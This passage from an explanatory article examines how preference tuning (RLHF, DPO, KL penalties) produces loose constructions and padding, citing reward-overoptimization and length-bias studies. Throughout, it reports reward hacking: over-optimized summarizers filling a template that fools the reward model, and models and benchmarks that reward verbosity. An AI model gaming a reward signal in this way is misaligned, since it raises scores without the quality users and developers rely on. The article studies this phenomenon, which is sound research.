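# Local coherence breakdowns in preference-tuned text and what they reveal about reward optimization

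## How preference tuning scores text, and what local coherence is

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training in which people or other language models compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then use those judgments to make the model's output more like the preferred responses. The resulting prose is fluent and usually answers the question, but occasionally a phrase reads smoothly without connecting to the text around it.

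Suppose someone asks why bread goes stale. Here are three invented sentences of the kind that could turn up in the answer:

- "Staling is not an event but a process."
- "Starch in the crumb recrystallizes as the loaf stands, highlighting the importance of good ingredients."
- "Moisture is the quiet grammar of the crumb."

The sentence about events rejects a view that nobody holds. It is a contrast construction, a phrase that rejects one thing to affirm another. Such a phrase is useful only against a live alternative, meaning a view or option that the context gives the reader some reason to consider. If the person had asked "Did I underbake it?", then "This is not a baking fault but a change in the starch" would be a good reply, because the question raised the possibility of a baking fault.

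The starch sentence begins well, but its trailing clause doesn't follow from the rest. A trailing clause is a phrase added to the end of a sentence, often beginning with an "-ing" verb, that comments on what came before. Recrystallizing starch does not show that ingredients matter, because even a loaf made from the best flour contains starch.

The metaphor in "the grammar of the crumb" could refer to any of several properties of grammar (it has rules, speakers follow it without noticing, it differs between languages). Nothing in or around the sentence indicates which one is meant, so a reader who tries to paraphrase it will get stuck. All of these phrases are loose constructions, which are grammatical and fluent but add no supported or relevant meaning where they stand.

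### What connects one sentence to the next

Local coherence is how well each clause or sentence connects in meaning to those next to it. It does not include the plan of the whole text, such as the order of sections in a scientific article. Linguists divide local coherence in different ways, but three kinds of link between neighbouring sentences cover most of it, and a reader can check each by hand.

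One link between neighbouring sentences is shared reference, where one mentions something the other introduced. Maimon and Tsarfaty (2023), in *A Novel Computational Modeling Foundation for Automatic Coherence Assessment*, give the example "Dan is nice. Even Su likes him."

Sentences can easily share a referent without being coherent. In *Discourse Coherence* (2025), Jurafsky and Martin use an example from the linguist Jerry Hobbs: a man takes a train from Paris to Istanbul, and he likes spinach. Both sentences are about the same man, but the pair is baffling. If the second sentence said that he had a conference to attend, it would explain the first. Readers must also be able to infer a relation between the sentences, such as cause, contrast or evidence. The relation doesn't need a connecting word. The Penn Discourse TreeBank, a hand-labelled collection that Jurafsky and Martin describe,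 has roughly 18,000 relations with an explicit marker such as "because" and 16,000 without one. A connecting word also can't create a relation that is missing. Maimon and Tsarfaty quote a speaker who says their father is dead and "that's why he has decided to smoke a pipe".

The remaining condition is relevance. Another of their examples describes a chemical spill in a laboratory and a professor who rushes the victim to the emergency bath, followed by a remark that the professor is a great musician. The pronoun's referent is clear and there is no contradiction, but the remark is irrelevant. *CoheSentia* (2023), a related benchmark of machine-written stories, ties this condition to the philosopher Paul Grice's account of how cooperative speakers keep to the point. For a chatbot answering a question, keeping to the point means addressing that question.

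Local coherence is different from fluency and factual accuracy. Fluent text is grammatical and reads easily, and the crumb metaphor is fluent in this sense. A text can also be coherent but false, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Lyon, so visitors to Lyon can climb it." The sentences about the train and the spinach, on the other hand, may both be true. The linguist Tanya Reinhart's 1980 theory, which Maimon and Tsarfaty build on, requires only that the sentences of a text could all be true together in some world, not necessarily ours. Fact-checking can therefore miss a break in coherence. A fact-checker would probably let the clause about good ingredients pass, because good ingredients are important.

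Jurafsky and Martin also observe that readers who meet the spinach sentence may work to make sense of it, for example by guessing that France has a spinach shortage. Some people who compare chatbot responses quickly probably also supply a missing connection themselves and give the response credit for it.

### From base model to tuned model

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, meaning it has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous amount of text. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives two models the same opening, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, an untuned model from Meta, names George W. Bush, then drifts to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu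 3 405B, a tuned model, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops. In this example, at least, training after the base stage improves local coherence far more than it harms it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes before preference tuning. Developers collect example responses and train the model to imitate them token by token. Each token provides its own training signal, so the model learns loose phrases that are common in the examples.

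The next step replaces imitation with judgment. Because people cannot score every response that later training will generate, developers train a reward model to stand in for them. This is typically a language model with an added layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number. It learns from pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. The usual assumption connecting scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

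$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$, and the left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if $y_1$ scores 0.3 higher, its chance is about 57%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

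Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to use. The model under training, known as the policy, generates responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward responses that scored well. Without a brake this would push the policy toward whatever strange text the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

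$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The policy is $\pi$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts from the training set $D$ and the policy's own responses. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's responses, and it is zero when the two policies agree. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting.

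This objective has an exact best answer:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The ideal policy $\pi^*$ is proportional to the reference policy times the exponential of $r/\beta$, where $r$ is the reward. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the equation for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*]$ for any one prompt. The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

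Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same equation. Solving it for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$, where the $Z(x)$ term is the same for both responses to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so that term cancels. Developers can then train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. DPO still compares whole responses, and in theory its target is still the same ideal policy.

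An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare responses, and it can replace the human labelers or the reward model. Lambert reproduces an influential judging prompt from the MT-Bench evaluation. Under this prompt, the judge must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and ignore length. Relevance applies to the response as a whole, and no criterion covers how one sentence connects to the next.

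Actual training recipes are more complicated than this sequence. According to Lambert, leading models go through many rounds of training, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and several recent recipes involve training specialist models separately and then distilling them into one. The developers of the most complex models have not released the full details, so outsiders can rarely tell which stage produced a given habit in a commercial chatbot.

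### How a slight preference becomes a habit

The formula for the ideal policy has a consequence that matters for small turns of phrase. Divide its probability for one response by its probability for another, and $Z(x)$ drops out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

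Let $y_1$ be a response that contains a stock contrast, and let $y_2$ be the same response without it. Suppose the contrast adds 0.3 to the reward, which corresponds to judges preferring $y_1$ about 57% of the time, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. Tuning then multiplies the odds of the contrast by $e^{0.3/0.1} = e^{3}$, or about 20. If the reference model used the contrast in 5% of responses, its odds were 5/95, or about 0.053. Tuning raises them to about 1.06, so the contrast now appears in about 51% of responses.

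The KL penalty resists this change, but too weakly to prevent it. Going from 5% to 51% raises the average reward by about 0.14 and the penalty by only about 0.09. The phrase would reach only 12 or 13% with $\beta$ at 0.3, but 95% with $\beta$ at 0.05. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) work out a more extreme case, with a reward gap of 0.1 and a $\beta$ of 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used. The better-scoring response ends up more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. Values of $\beta$ mean little by themselves, though, because the effect depends on the reward gap divided by $\beta$, and different reward models use different scales.

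The calculation assumes that the responses are otherwise identical, that the phrase starts at 5% throughout, and that its bonus is the same everywhere. Real responses differ in many ways at once, a phrase may bring other changes with it, and real training stops short of the ideal policy. The 51% therefore illustrates how strongly the objective can amplify a small preference, and is not a forecast for any particular model. The constant bonus is the most doubtful assumption, and the damage comes from the bonus ignoring context. A reward model that added 0.3 for the contrast where there was a real alternative and subtracted 0.3 where there was none would move the phrase to the places where it belongs.

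GX-Chen and colleagues point out that when two responses earn exactly the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the ideal policy as in the reference policy, whatever the value of $\beta$. A loose phrase that does not affect the reward therefore keeps the frequency it had after SFT. A consistent penalty of 0.3, by contrast, would cut our phrase from 5% to about 0.25%. If a habit is common in a tuned model, it may have raised the reward, it may have had no effect on the reward and come from earlier training, or it may have lowered the reward but training stopped too soon. We cannot tell which by counting the phrase in the finished model.

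The reward is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the quality people want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute the basic difficulty to compressing truthfulness, tone, safety and much else into one number, which means very different responses can receive the same score. Reward hacking is raising the score without raising the quality it stands for. Some researchers use a stricter definition that requires quality to fall, which would exclude an empty contrast that did the reader no harm. Experiments on summaries have measured such a fall under heavy optimization, and Lambert regards the problem as unavoidable whenever the reward is a learned model.

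### One score for a whole response

In the bread example, one answer explains the starch correctly but ends with the empty clause about good ingredients, while another gets the chemistry wrong. Any sensible judge picks the first, and the training signal then favours the whole response, including the empty clause. Working out which parts of an outcome deserve the reward is called the credit assignment problem. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes the standard setup, in which the reward model scores only the completed sequence, so every part of the response shares one score.

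Some of this error averages out over many thousands of comparisons, because the ingredients clause will also appear in losing answers and an irrelevant phrase should gain about as often as it loses. The error persists if the phrase is correlated with quality. For example, if the model whose answers usually won also favoured trailing clauses, a reward model could learn to score the clause as a sign of a good answer. Even without such a correlation, a comparison between two long answers yields a single choice, so the evidence against one weak clause is much weaker than the evidence about getting the chemistry right.

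Several methods try to divide the score more finely. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes one called RED, which uses a reward model's internal states to estimate how much each token contributed to the total. RED improved on giving every token equal credit. According to the survey, this suggests that reward models already contain more detailed information than their single output shows. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides each sentence's reward among its tokens, in shares that add up to that reward. Such methods can assign existing credit to the right tokens, but they cannot penalize a flaw that the reward model missed. If the reward model gives the sentence about starch a perfect score with its trailing clause included, no way of dividing that score will penalize the clause.

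Scoring smaller parts of a response does not address repetition across responses. A reader who meets "not an event but a process" once may find it crisp, but will probably find it tiresome after forty answers built the same way. The reward $r(x,y)$ cannot reflect this because it takes in only one prompt and one response. The objective averages these separate scores, so a response earns the same reward whether a phrase it uses is rare in the policy's output or appears in half of it. A judge comparing single responses can notice a phrase that recurs within one of them, but not that the other thirty-nine answers used it too. The KL penalty does depend on how often the policy uses a phrase, but it measures departure from the reference policy. If the reference policy already overuses the phrase, the penalty does not discourage the trained policy from using it at the same rate.

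There is also evidence that the preference signal is spread unevenly across a response. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared a DPO-trained model based on Llama 3 8B with the SFT model it came from. On 1,000 instructions, the KL divergence between the two models was high over the early tokens and fell markedly as the response went on. The paper also tested training on truncated responses from preference datasets. On one dataset, a reward model trained on the first 40% of each response picked the better answer on RewardBench 76.4% of the time, against 75.9% for a model trained on full responses. A DPO model trained on the first half of each response did about as well as one trained on full responses, with length-adjusted win rates of 25.2% and 24.9% respectively.

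At face value, this suggests that preference tuning gives little direct instruction about how sentences late in a response should end, but the averages could mislead. In the 40% experiment, the reward model's accuracy fell from 81% to 70% on chat, the part of the test closest to ordinary prose, and a gain on reasoning problems made up the difference. The divergence curve comes from a single pair of models, and both saw the same preceding text at every step. Once the tuned model has opened a response in its new style, the SFT model may continue in that style too, so the divergence late in the response could be small even if the SFT model would never have reached that ending from its own opening. An average over 1,000 responses could also hide large changes at a few places, such as after a comma, where a trailing clause may or may not begin.

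## Summaries trained too hard against a reward model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, many of them requests for advice. They trained a reward model on labelers' choices between pairs of summaries, then used it for reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty. Moderate optimization against the reward model worked very well. Labelers preferred the summaries of a tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size.

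The team also tested how far they could optimize against the reward model before its scores stopped being useful. They trained summarizers against an earlier version of the model with progressively weaker KL penalties, then asked labelers to compare the results with the reference summaries. Human ratings rose under light optimization. As the penalty weakened further, ratings fell below the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them, meaning that people tended to like higher-scoring summaries less.

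The paper includes samples from a summarizer whose KL divergence from the SFT model had reached 250 nats (units of natural logarithm). The task capped summaries at 48 tokens. If the samples stayed within that limit, the divergence was about 5 nats per token, which means the tuned model gave a typical token of its own summaries well over a hundred times the probability that the SFT model gave it.

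One post came from a tenant whose fridge had been broken for a month. The over-optimized summary opens with a landlord who "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" It continues with "negatively effecting lease both financially and relationally thoght wise?" and ends, after some swearing, with "please pls halp". As Stiennon and colleagues point out, the gist survives. The summary still mentions a landlord, a fridge and a delay, but it no longer connects its parts coherently. A lease has no relationships to damage, and "thoght wise" doesn't modify anything. The reference summary mentions discussions with the landlord but no compromise offer.

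The other samples show that these phrases come from a single template, which the summarizer filled in with nouns from each post. The summaries about an employee who watches Netflix, a roommate who pockets rent and a person looking for work all mention a reasonable compromise too. In another, a man who only wants to take up gymnastics is harming his progress "academically". All of the samples contain "negatively effecting".

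The paper doesn't explain why the template scored well, but each slot resembles something that a good summary of an advice post does, such as naming the obstacle or ending with the poster's question. The reward model was trained on ordinary summaries, where those parts usually make sense, and had probably seen very little text that included them without making sense.

Some probes of the later reward models point the same way. The larger one scored an original summary above a version with the participants' roles reversed 97% of the time. It scored the first three sentences of a post above the same sentences in shuffled order only 76% of the time, and a post's title above the title repeated twice only 58% of the time. So it tracked who did what to whom much better than it tracked order or pointless repetition. (Shuffling three sentences sometimes does little harm, so nobody should expect 100%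 there. The title repeated twice is harder to excuse.)

### A gold model in place of people

Human ratings are expensive, so Stiennon and colleagues could measure only a coarse curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got a much finer one by replacing the human raters with a model. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences for earlier work, and treated its scores as the true measure of quality. They used this "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized against a proxy and used the gold model to track quality.

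They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which involves no further training: the initial model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. For both methods they measured the distance from the initial policy as

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

For best-of-$n$ the divergence has a known value, $\log n - (n-1)/n$. It is 0 when $n$ is 1, and about 5.9 when $n$ is 1,000, which makes $d$ about 2.4. The average gold score $R$, counted from the initial policy's average and in standard deviations, then followed these curves:

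$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\, d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the data, and these $\beta$s are unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ is how strongly the curve bends back down.

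With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, values chosen for convenience, the best-of-$n$ curve has slope $1 - 0.5d$. The slope reaches zero at $d = 2$, where the gold score peaks at $2 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1$. This distance corresponds to a divergence of 4, or picking the best of about 147 responses. At $d = 3$, which takes about 22,000 responses, the gold score has fallen to 0.75, about the same as picking the best of 6. At $d = 4$ the gold score is back to zero, although the proxy score has risen throughout.

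Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then ran the experiment up to 60,000 and found that it still held. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it can't be right near the start, and they chose it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mostly because optimization produces text unlike anything in the proxy's training data, and the proxy's scores no longer track quality on such text. The Reddit template is a good example. Independent noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score would raise the gold score and the noise in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, half of any gain in the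 proxy would be real, so the gold score would keep rising.

### What size, data and the penalty changed

Larger proxies withstood optimization better. In the reinforcement learning runs, $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, while $\alpha$ stayed about the same. A smaller $\beta$ moves the peak outward and upward. With $\alpha$ at 1, for instance, reducing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 shifts the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises it from about 1.4 to 1.8.

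More comparisons also helped, but below about 2,000 the proxies did little better than chance, whatever their size. Training on the same 2,000 four times changed nothing, while 8,000 different comparisons made a clear difference. A larger policy gained less from the optimization than a smaller one and peaked at almost the same distance.

More surprisingly, a stronger KL penalty in these experiments acted like stopping the training sooner. The run settled earlier on the same curve of gold score against distance, with no better score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. They also warn against comparing distances between methods, since reinforcement learning moves much further than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. The summarizer's 250 nats and the 10 nats of best-of-60,000 therefore can't be compared directly as measures of damage.

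The main limit of the design is that the standard of quality is itself a model. One of the paper's examples shows this, perhaps unintentionally. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best-of-10 answer was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48, and the best-of-1,000 answer was a tornado, with a reasonably low score of −0.34. But the best-of-30,000 answer, which described a pothole as "a structural vulnerability", scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. A single question proves little, and the paper notes that single questions don't follow the average trend. But if people have less in common with the gold model than its proxies do, the curves understate the problem. Gao and colleagues say this gap between labels and human intent is the main thing their experiment leaves out. The smaller Reddit study still matters because its ratings came from people.

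The riddle answers are also grammatical, unlike "pls halp". Best-of-$n$ can only choose among texts that the initial model would write, so it can pick an irrelevant answer but is unlikely to find one in an unfamiliar style like that one.

### Later tests, with newer models and with DPO

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is the closest recent retest. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and went up to best-of-8,192. They studied the effect of data, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe cleanly. As the number of comparisons $M$ grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score rose very slowly, in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. On that curve, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 improves the score as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000.

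The fit is excellent for the smallest proxy ($R^2$ of 0.992), but plain $\log M$ fits almost as well (0.990), so the square root is not certain. The finding also held when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-$n$ with the optimal policy for the KL-penalized objective, which they approximated by reweighting sampled responses. They have not yet tested human preferences or actual policy training.

DPO can be over-optimized too, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes on the same Reddit summarization data, using DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the dataset's summaries. The win rate (the share of comparisons won) rose and then fell with distance. With a loose constraint, most runs peaked after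 a quarter of the data. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is much better established than the exact shape of the curve.

This happens partly because DPO's loss depends only on the probabilities of the responses in its training pairs, which leaves the model's behaviour on everything else loosely constrained. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) shows the effect. As training went on, the model kept getting better at identifying which of two unseen responses people had preferred, but the win rate of its own responses peaked and then declined. In a reinforcement learning run on the same dataset, reward and win rate rose together over the whole range tested, though a single run is weak evidence that there is no peak. *RePO* (2025), which tests another relative of DPO, also found that Gao's formula fits GPT-4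 win rates, though with a different measure of distance.

Results are more mixed in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), where Raychev, Lile and Rafailov used an online form of DPO to train models to write stories. The policy kept generating new pairs of stories, and a smaller LLM judge picked the better story in each pair. A larger judge, trained on Reddit votes, provided the gold ratings. In one run, the gold rating rose to 803 Elo (a score computed from wins and losses, as in chess) and then fell to 501. But in another set of runs, loosening the constraint fiftyfold raised the best gold rating from 357 to 1,122, so weaker constraints do not always hurt, at least within the range they tried.

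Raychev and colleagues also found that in one of the successful runs, 94% of the stories began with the same line when the gold rating was at its highest. During training, the judge only compared pairs of stories from the same policy, so when both opened with the same line, neither could lose the comparison because of it.

### Gross and mild breakdown

Those stories are closer to what people complain about in chatbots than the fridge summary is. The Reddit samples show a gross breakdown, in which spelling, grammar and sense fail together, and readers can see it without a statistical test. A mild breakdown is an occasional loose construction in an otherwise useful answer. Wang and colleagues observe that reward hacking in current models "rarely looks like total task collapse".

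Developers of released models have good reasons to stop training long before 250 nats. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, from Lambert's course, describes a typical bad run, in which the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and decline. A developer who watches those evaluations can keep the version from the peak. Developers can also collect new comparisons, as Stiennon and colleagues did when they trained their next reward model on data that included more than 10,000 comparisons involving summarizers optimized against the earlier one. Any labeler will mark down "pls halp", so a new round of labels soon corrects it. A smooth but empty trailing clause is much less likely to make a response lose the comparison, so more labels of the same kind may never remove it.

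A mild habit can also develop without the policy moving far. In the earlier calculation, where tuning took a stock contrast from 5% of responses to 51%, the policy moved by only about 0.9 nats, less than a two-hundredth of the drift in the Reddit samples. A habit like that can develop while average quality is still rising. Coarse ratings would probably miss it too. The Reddit labelers scored coherence, defined as how easy a summary is to read on its own, on a scale of 1 to 7, and all the models they rated that way did well. Even a bare post title, "Screwed up with boss... what should I do?", got a 7.

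The Reddit experiment shows that optimizing a learned reward can badly damage local coherence. It is poor evidence about where the mild habits come from, because a curve of average quality looks the same whether those habits began with the reward or with the SFT examples.

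## Longer answers and padding

Length is a surface feature, a property of wording or layout that can vary while the content stays the same. It is the easiest surface feature to study because a program can count tokens, while nobody has an equally easy way to count empty clauses. Evidence about length is therefore much better than evidence about any loose construction. Wang and colleagues place verbosity in the most common class of reward hacking.

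Researchers had noticed by 2020 that models wrote more after reinforcement learning, but they mostly dismissed the added length as a quirk of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the apparent improvement came from length. They tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains technical answers from the Stack Exchange sites that users ranked with upvotes. In RLCD, a model wrote both responses and was instructed to make one worse, for example by being unhelpful.

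The team sampled eight responses to each prompt and measured how closely the reward tracked length within each set. They also sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after tuning within each bin. On WebGPT, rewards within bins hardly rose, although they should have if tuning had improved the answers in ways other than length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
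| Pairs whose label favoured the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after tuning | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that length did not explain | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

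Stack looks better partly because its SFT answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

For the bottom row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $L$ is a target length, which they set to 156 tokens for WebGPT. A response of 156 tokens scores 1, and one of 78 or 234 tokens scores 0.5, regardless of content. Models trained on this reward did about as well as those trained on a learned reward.

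LLM judges decided these win rates and may have favoured length, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight SFT responses gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on the formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so training on length changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect this is due to the KL penalty, which discourages repetition and gibberish and may lead the model to add tokens through fuller description instead. When they removed the penalty, the answers grew to 167 tokens but the win rate fell to 53%.

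The labels favoured the longer response only 56% of the time, but the resulting reward had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through several rounds of reward model training and found that the model's predictions stayed close to 50/50 on most of them. Where its predictions were confident, they mostly favoured the longer response, even when the label favoured the shorter one. Length seems to be an easy pattern to learn in data that are otherwise hard to learn from. A small preference for length in the labels can therefore become a strong one in the reward model before the policy amplifies it further.

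DPO lengthened responses too, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT. But the effect depends on the quality being judged. When a reward model was trained on judgments of harmlessness, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and tuning with it did not lengthen responses, perhaps because a short refusal is usually harmless.

### What padding does to an answer

A long answer can be coherent, but it can lose coherence when the text continues after the content is complete. Someone in the WebGPT data asked why adults don't roll off the bed. Before tuning, the model answered with one sentence about muscle memory, and after tuning it wrote seven sentences. The fifth mentions medical conditions that make people more likely to fall out, and the sixth suggests treating them. The seventh concludes that staying in bed is "mostly a matter of choice and comfort" and not the result of a physical limitation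 that stops people getting off the bed. This doesn't address the question, which wasn't about getting off the bed, and it conflicts with the answer's first sentence, which attributed staying in bed entirely to muscle control.

An invented case shows the steps more slowly. Someone asks "Can I freeze milk?" and gets a complete answer in twelve words: "Yes. Pour a little out first, because milk expands as it freezes." Two stages of lengthening then add these clauses:

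| Stage | Added clause | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Thaw it in the fridge and shake it before use," | New advice that the person will need |
| 1 | "because the fat separates." | The reason for shaking |
| 1 | "Leaving some space in the bottle gives the milk room to expand." | Nothing new: it restates the advice to pour some out |
| 2 | "Freezing is a convenient way to preserve many foods," | A true generalization about foods the person didn't mention |
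| 2 | "helping households reduce waste." | A benefit of freezing, for someone who already wants to do it |
| 2 | "It is therefore important to understand how milk behaves in the freezer." | A claim of importance that does not follow from reducing waste |

The first stage adds useful thawing advice. By the end of the second, 37 of the answer's 63 words add nothing. Every sentence is still about freezing or milk, so the answer maintains shared reference and would pass a check for repeated nouns. It fails on relevance instead, and it uses "therefore" where there is no inference.

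A reward that rises with length credits each of the six clauses only for its length. Unlike a bonus for a single phrase, it can also accumulate with each added sentence. Suppose each extra sentence raises the reward by 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The ideal policy then multiplies the odds of an answer with one extra sentence, relative to the same answer without it, by $e$, or about 2.7. For five extra sentences the factor is $e^5$, or about 148. Once the useful points run out, restatements and generalizations are easy ways to add those sentences.

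This makes padding a plausible source of trailing clauses and other loose constructions, but Singhal and colleagues counted tokens, not clauses. The answer about the bed is an illustration and can't show how much of the added length was empty.

### A benchmark that rewarded length

Length also distorted the tests that developers used to compare models, so a developer could gain more from adding one line to the prompt than from using a better model. AlpacaEval was a popular leaderboard in which a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo beat its own ordinary answers 22.9% of the time when asked to be concise and 64.3% of the time when asked for detail.

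Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices. In slightly simplified notation, the predicted probability that a model beats the baseline on instruction $x$ is

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The number $\theta$ measures how good the model is compared with the baseline. The length difference between the two answers is $\Delta$, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The number $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choice for this model. The last term adjusts for how hard the instruction is. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so the step from long to very long matters less than the step from average to long. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate how often the judge would have preferred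 the model if both answers were the same length.

A model exactly as good as the baseline has $\theta = 0$. If $\phi = 0.6$, difficulty has no effect and the model's answer is longer by one standard deviation, the length term is $0.6 \times 0.76$, or about 0.46, and the predicted win rate is 61%. Without the length term, the predicted win rate is 50%.

On the real leaderboard, the correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also reordered the models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A Mistral model tuned with DPO, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. Dubois and colleagues report that the models that lost the most were open models that had been through RLHF, which fits the suspicion that their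 training had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

The corrected ranking agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for one of two answers from anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The p-value was 0.07, so the improvement could still be luck, and the voters too may like long answers.

The method removes the average effect of length whatever its cause, so models lose credit for longer answers whether the extra length is useful information or padding. It can also be gamed. When GPT-4's answers were cut to a few characters, except where they were already winning, its corrected win rate was 25.9%, compared with 3.7% on the old measure. An added safeguard lowered the corrected rate only to 12.2%. Length penalties during training also have side effects, such as the overconfidence that Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) measured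 in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

### Newer rewards, and length again

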